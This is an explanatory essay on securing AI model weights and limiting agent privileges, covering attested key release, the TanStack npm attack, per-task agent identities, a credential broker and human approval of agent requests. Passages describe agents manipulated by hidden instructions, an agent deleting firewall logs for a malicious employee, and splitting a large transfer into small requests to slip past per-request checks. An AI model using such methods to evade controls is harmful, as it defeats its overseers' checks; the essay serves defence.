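The servers that run a model for customers, called inference servers, have to load its weights before they can answer anything. Servers crash and restart at any hour, and a busy service starts more of them when demand rises, so nobody can approve each load. A laboratory could therefore remove every engineer's standing right to read the weights and still have thousands of machines that are allowed to read them at any time.

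### A permanent right to renew

A server that needs constant access can still use short-lived credentials. If its token lasts 15 minutes, the issuer creates 35,040 tokens a year for that server, and no person reviews any of them. The server keeps its right to obtain new tokens, so an intruder who controls it can keep renewing for as long as he stays, much as OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face.

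Servers could have temporary access to the stored model files, because loading them is quick. Suppose a server restarts once a week and takes 15 minutes to load the weights. It needs access to the files for only 0.15% of the week, and the issuer could refuse credentials to any server that hasn't just restarted. This would stop an intruder from using a long-running server to fetch other models. It would not protect the model that the server is running, since those weights stay in its memory all week.

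Limiting what each renewal gives usually helps more. The server's token can cover one checkpoint and work only from the server's own network address. The company can also rebuild each server weekly from a clean copy and give it a new identity, so an intruder has to break in again.

How many organizations do any of this is unclear, since CyberArk's published figures don't separate programs from people.

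### Releasing the key only to approved software

With attested key release, a server can decrypt the weights only after it proves what hardware and software it is running. The proof is called an attestation. The details vary between products, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, including the program that runs the model. Any change to the program changes its fingerprint.
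3. The server creates a key pair in a protected part of its memory and asks for the decryption key. The key service sends back a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprints, the random number and the server's new public key. The private key it signs with is specific to the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
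5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the laboratory's list of approved software.
6. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the server's public key and sends it. Only that server can open it.

The AI chips that do the calculations need a similar check, because the weights have to reach them too.

| What an intruder tries | Does attested key release stop him? |
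|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted files from storage | Yes, the copy is useless without the key |
| Using a server's stolen token on his own computer | Yes, his computer can't produce the right report |
| Restarting a server with an altered program | Yes, the fingerprint no longer matches |
| Exploiting a flaw in the approved program while it runs | No, the fingerprints date from startup |
| Adding his own program to the approved list | No |

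The server must decrypt the weights to use them. Without memory protection, an administrator may be able to read the weights as soon as they load. Confidential computing can hide them from whoever operates the machine, but the approved program still has full access, and so does an intruder who takes control of that program.

Attested key release makes human approval practical again because people approve each version of the server software instead of each restart. Nobody can review 1,000 restarts a week, but two people can review the five new versions a laboratory might release in a week. They also have to remove old versions from the list of approved versions, or an intruder could start one with a known flaw and receive the key. Anyone who can edit the list without a second person's approval effectively has standing access to the weights.

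Chip makers already sell processors and AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, with the features needed for confidential computing. There is less evidence of how widely laboratories use them to protect model weights. Anthropic was considering a study of confidential computing for early 2026, which suggests that it wasn't yet using the technology everywhere.

The approved list also depends on the system that builds the software. If an intruder alters the server program before the laboratory records its fingerprint, the key service will release the key to the altered version.

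### Build pipelines and the TanStack compromise

The automated jobs in a build pipeline, which test and release software, used to need a permanent password or token for every service they accessed. With identity federation, a service instead accepts a short-lived token from the system that runs the job.

GitHub recommends this to people who publish on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026) lists "trusted publishing instead of tokens" first. A package's owner tells npm once which GitHub repository and workflow (a scripted series of jobs) may publish it. When the workflow runs, GitHub can issue it an OIDC token that names both, and npm accepts the package on that basis, so the owner has no permanent npm token that someone could steal.

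TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web applications, had adopted trusted publishing, but on 11 May 2026 an attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker stole no npm tokens. The attacker ran their own code inside the release workflow, which had permission to obtain publishing tokens, and used one to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the software had failed its tests.

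Expiry gave no protection, because even a token that stopped working when the run ended would have lasted long enough. The first of the two workflow runs started at 19:15:44 UTC. The first malicious package reached npm at 19:20:39, and the run ended eight seconds later.

The malicious packages also carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how software was built. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records, acknowledges that they did not protect anyone in this case. The records named the correct repository and workflow because the packages did come from there. An attested server has the same weakness, because a signed report can identify the software without showing who has taken control of it.

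TanStack concluded that trusted publishing doesn't require a review of each release, so any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a publishing token. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) point out that such a token can cover every package tied to the repository. The workflow's right to publish never expired and extended well beyond the one step that needed it.

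A company can reduce this risk by publishing from a separate job that receives the finished package, runs no other code, and is the only job allowed to request a token. With this setup, the malicious code could not have requested a token, because it ran during the tests. It might still have altered the package before the publishing job received it, which is a reason to also have a person approve each release. TanStack is considering manual review with short-lived tokens of the older kind, or a check that detects publishing from an unexpected step.

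An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, within half an hour of the first malicious package. TanStack had no alert of its own. It thinks it was lucky that the attacker broke the tests, because a more careful one might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. By the time of the report, the tokens hardly mattered because the malicious packages were already public. npm doesn't let owners withdraw packages that other software depends on, so these stayed available until npm's staff removed them.

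The attacker stole many kinds of credentials from computers that installed the packages, including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and private SSH keys. A short-lived token had thus given the attacker access to permanent credentials. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the campaign extended beyond TanStack and compromised more than 170 packages that day.

### What OpenAI lost

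The attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI confirms in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) that the attacker took "limited credential material" from source code repositories those employees could access. It found no misuse of the credentials and no sign that the attacker had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't specify what the credentials were or how long they were valid. A short-lived token was misused at TanStack, but nothing similar is known to have happened at OpenAI.

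The same repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications, which let users' computers tell genuine applications from fakes. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution, but it scheduled the final revocation of the old Mac certificate for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, because revoking it sooner could have blocked people from installing or first opening genuine OpenAI applications. Until then, it arranged for Apple's approval process to reject new software signed with the old certificate.

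This was the second such replacement in a short time. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a malicious version of another JavaScript package, Axios, had earlier got into the workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI then began tightening its defenses, including how it handles sensitive credentials in build pipelines, but the two employees' devices hadn't yet received the new settings.

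A company can keep the private keys for its signing certificates in a hardware security module, as it would an issuer's signing key, instead of in repositories that employees can copy to a laptop. A separate service can then request signatures for approved releases.

### A separate identity for each agent and task

An AI agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, is harder to restrict than a build job. A build job does the same things every time, so somebody can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent that fixes faults might need a log file on Monday and a database on Tuesday, and a company that wants to avoid interruptions may give it permanent access to both.

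The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, including the US National Security Agency (CISA, 2026). It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing any agent that isn't in a trusted register. It also recommends that agents use just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, and that these expire when the job is complete.

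They also want systems to check an agent's rights at each action, not only when it starts. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using the permissions it received at startup. After an intruder compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent makes account changes that should each have required a new check.

Suppose that Marta asks an agent to find out why a customer database is slow. If it works under her login, an intruder who manipulates it gets everything she can do. Instead, the company can create an identity for this task alone, with permission to read one database's performance logs for an hour. The agent's rights should be

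(Marta's rights) ∩ (the rights the task needs),

meaning only those that appear in both sets. If the agent starts a second agent to examine one of the logs, that agent should get a subset of the first one's rights, with an expiry time no later. Rights can then only narrow as agents pass work along. The agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom.

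Another of their scenarios shows why the rights of the person making the request matter. A company gives a software update agent wide access to its devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A credential that lasted only an hour would not have helped, since the agent was doing its normal job. Limiting the agent to the permissions it shared with the employee would have prevented it from deleting anything the employee couldn't delete himself.

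Even with narrowed rights, an agent that reads a document containing hidden instructions may misuse whatever rights Marta and the task have in common. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, which clearly excludes work on servers that hold a frontier model's weights.

### A broker that keeps the credentials

One way to keep an AI agent from leaking a credential is never to give it one. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design in which agents have no standing right to change live systems. An agent submits a proposed change, such as opening one firewall port to a certain range of addresses. A separate admission system decides whether the change is acceptable and, if so, signs a certificate stating exactly what it approved.

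The agent then sends its request to the broker with the certificate. The broker checks that:

- the signature is valid and the certificate is still in date;
- the request matches the approved action, target and settings;
- nobody has used the certificate before;
- the company hasn't changed its policy or revoked its approvals since;
- the system hasn't changed in a way that makes the approval out of date;
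- the broker or the target system can enforce every limit in the certificate.

If all the checks pass, the broker obtains a credential for that change and uses it to make the change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, which manages clusters of machines, and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest session AWS allows. If AWS can't restrict a credential to a particular setting, such as a port number, the broker's proxy inspects the request before forwarding it.

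In a prototype that He and Yu tested 5,000 times in each configuration, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Nobody would notice that delay when changing a firewall, but it would be far too long for systems that adjust themselves thousands of times a second.

He and Yu also tested nine kinds of bad request or fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and changes to the target after approval. The broker blocked all 1,000 cases of each kind. This is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker, because the designers chose the cases themselves and repeated each kind many times. They also simulated the network failures and crashes. In the results they list, the broker or its proxy handled every request, so the tests do not show what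 happens if an agent finds a forgotten password and contacts the target directly. He and Yu assume that the target would refuse.

When He and Yu revoked older certificates by raising a central counter, the broker refused all of them within 5.2 seconds. But the counter is global, so a company can't use it to stop one agent without also cancelling every other agent's pending approvals. Raising it also doesn't cancel AWS credentials that the broker has already obtained, which can last up to 15 minutes.

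The broker doesn't judge whether a change is wise. He and Yu acknowledge that it will carry out a malicious proposal if the admission system approves it. The broker also needs permanent authority to obtain powerful credentials, so the company has moved the standing privilege from many agents to one heavily guarded program. That is probably a good trade, for the same reasons that one well-protected signing key is better than many permanent keys on laptops.

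The design controls changes to systems but lets agents keep read-only access so that they can gather evidence for their proposals. This leaves a gap for model weights, because stealing them requires only reading them. A laboratory would also have to send every request to read or copy weights through the broker and exclude weights from the agents' ordinary read access.

### Can people keep up with agents' requests?

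The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". But the agencies also warn in the May guidance that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

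Suppose 100 agents each make 20 privileged requests an hour, and a careful approver needs two minutes for each request. The company would need 67 people approving requests continuously. If only 1% of the requests need human approval, one person could handle them in 40 minutes of each hour. The broker from He and Yu handled up to 240 AWS requests a second before AWS began refusing them, and reviewing that many by hand would take 28,800 people.

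So human approval can keep pace only if software decides nearly everything, and the protection depends on how well the designers sort requests. Rules that check each request separately can miss a large transfer split into small ones. If an agent may send out 1 MB per request without approval, it can send 1 TB in a million requests, which would take about 70 minutes at 240 a second. The rules therefore need to set a limit on the total, like the weekly cap in the specimen policy, and require a person's approval to exceed it.

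Other agents could do some of the reviewing. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. This helps more when the reviewers make different mistakes. If each of two agents independently misses 10% of bad requests, together they miss 1%. If they run on the same model and the same hidden instruction fools both, they may still miss close to 10%.

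An agent writes its own justification and can produce a convincing one in seconds, true or not, so approvers should see the exact action, target and settings, which He and Yu's certificates contain. The broker then refuses anything that differs from what they approved. Approvers can still misjudge a complicated change, so the laboratory should test them with deliberately bad requests from agents, as it would with requests from engineers.

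Most agents can wait for access more easily than people can. The agencies recommend that, by default, an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. An engineer repairing a failed server at 3 a.m. may need access within minutes, but an agent tidying old code can submit a request and work on something else until the approver arrives in the morning.
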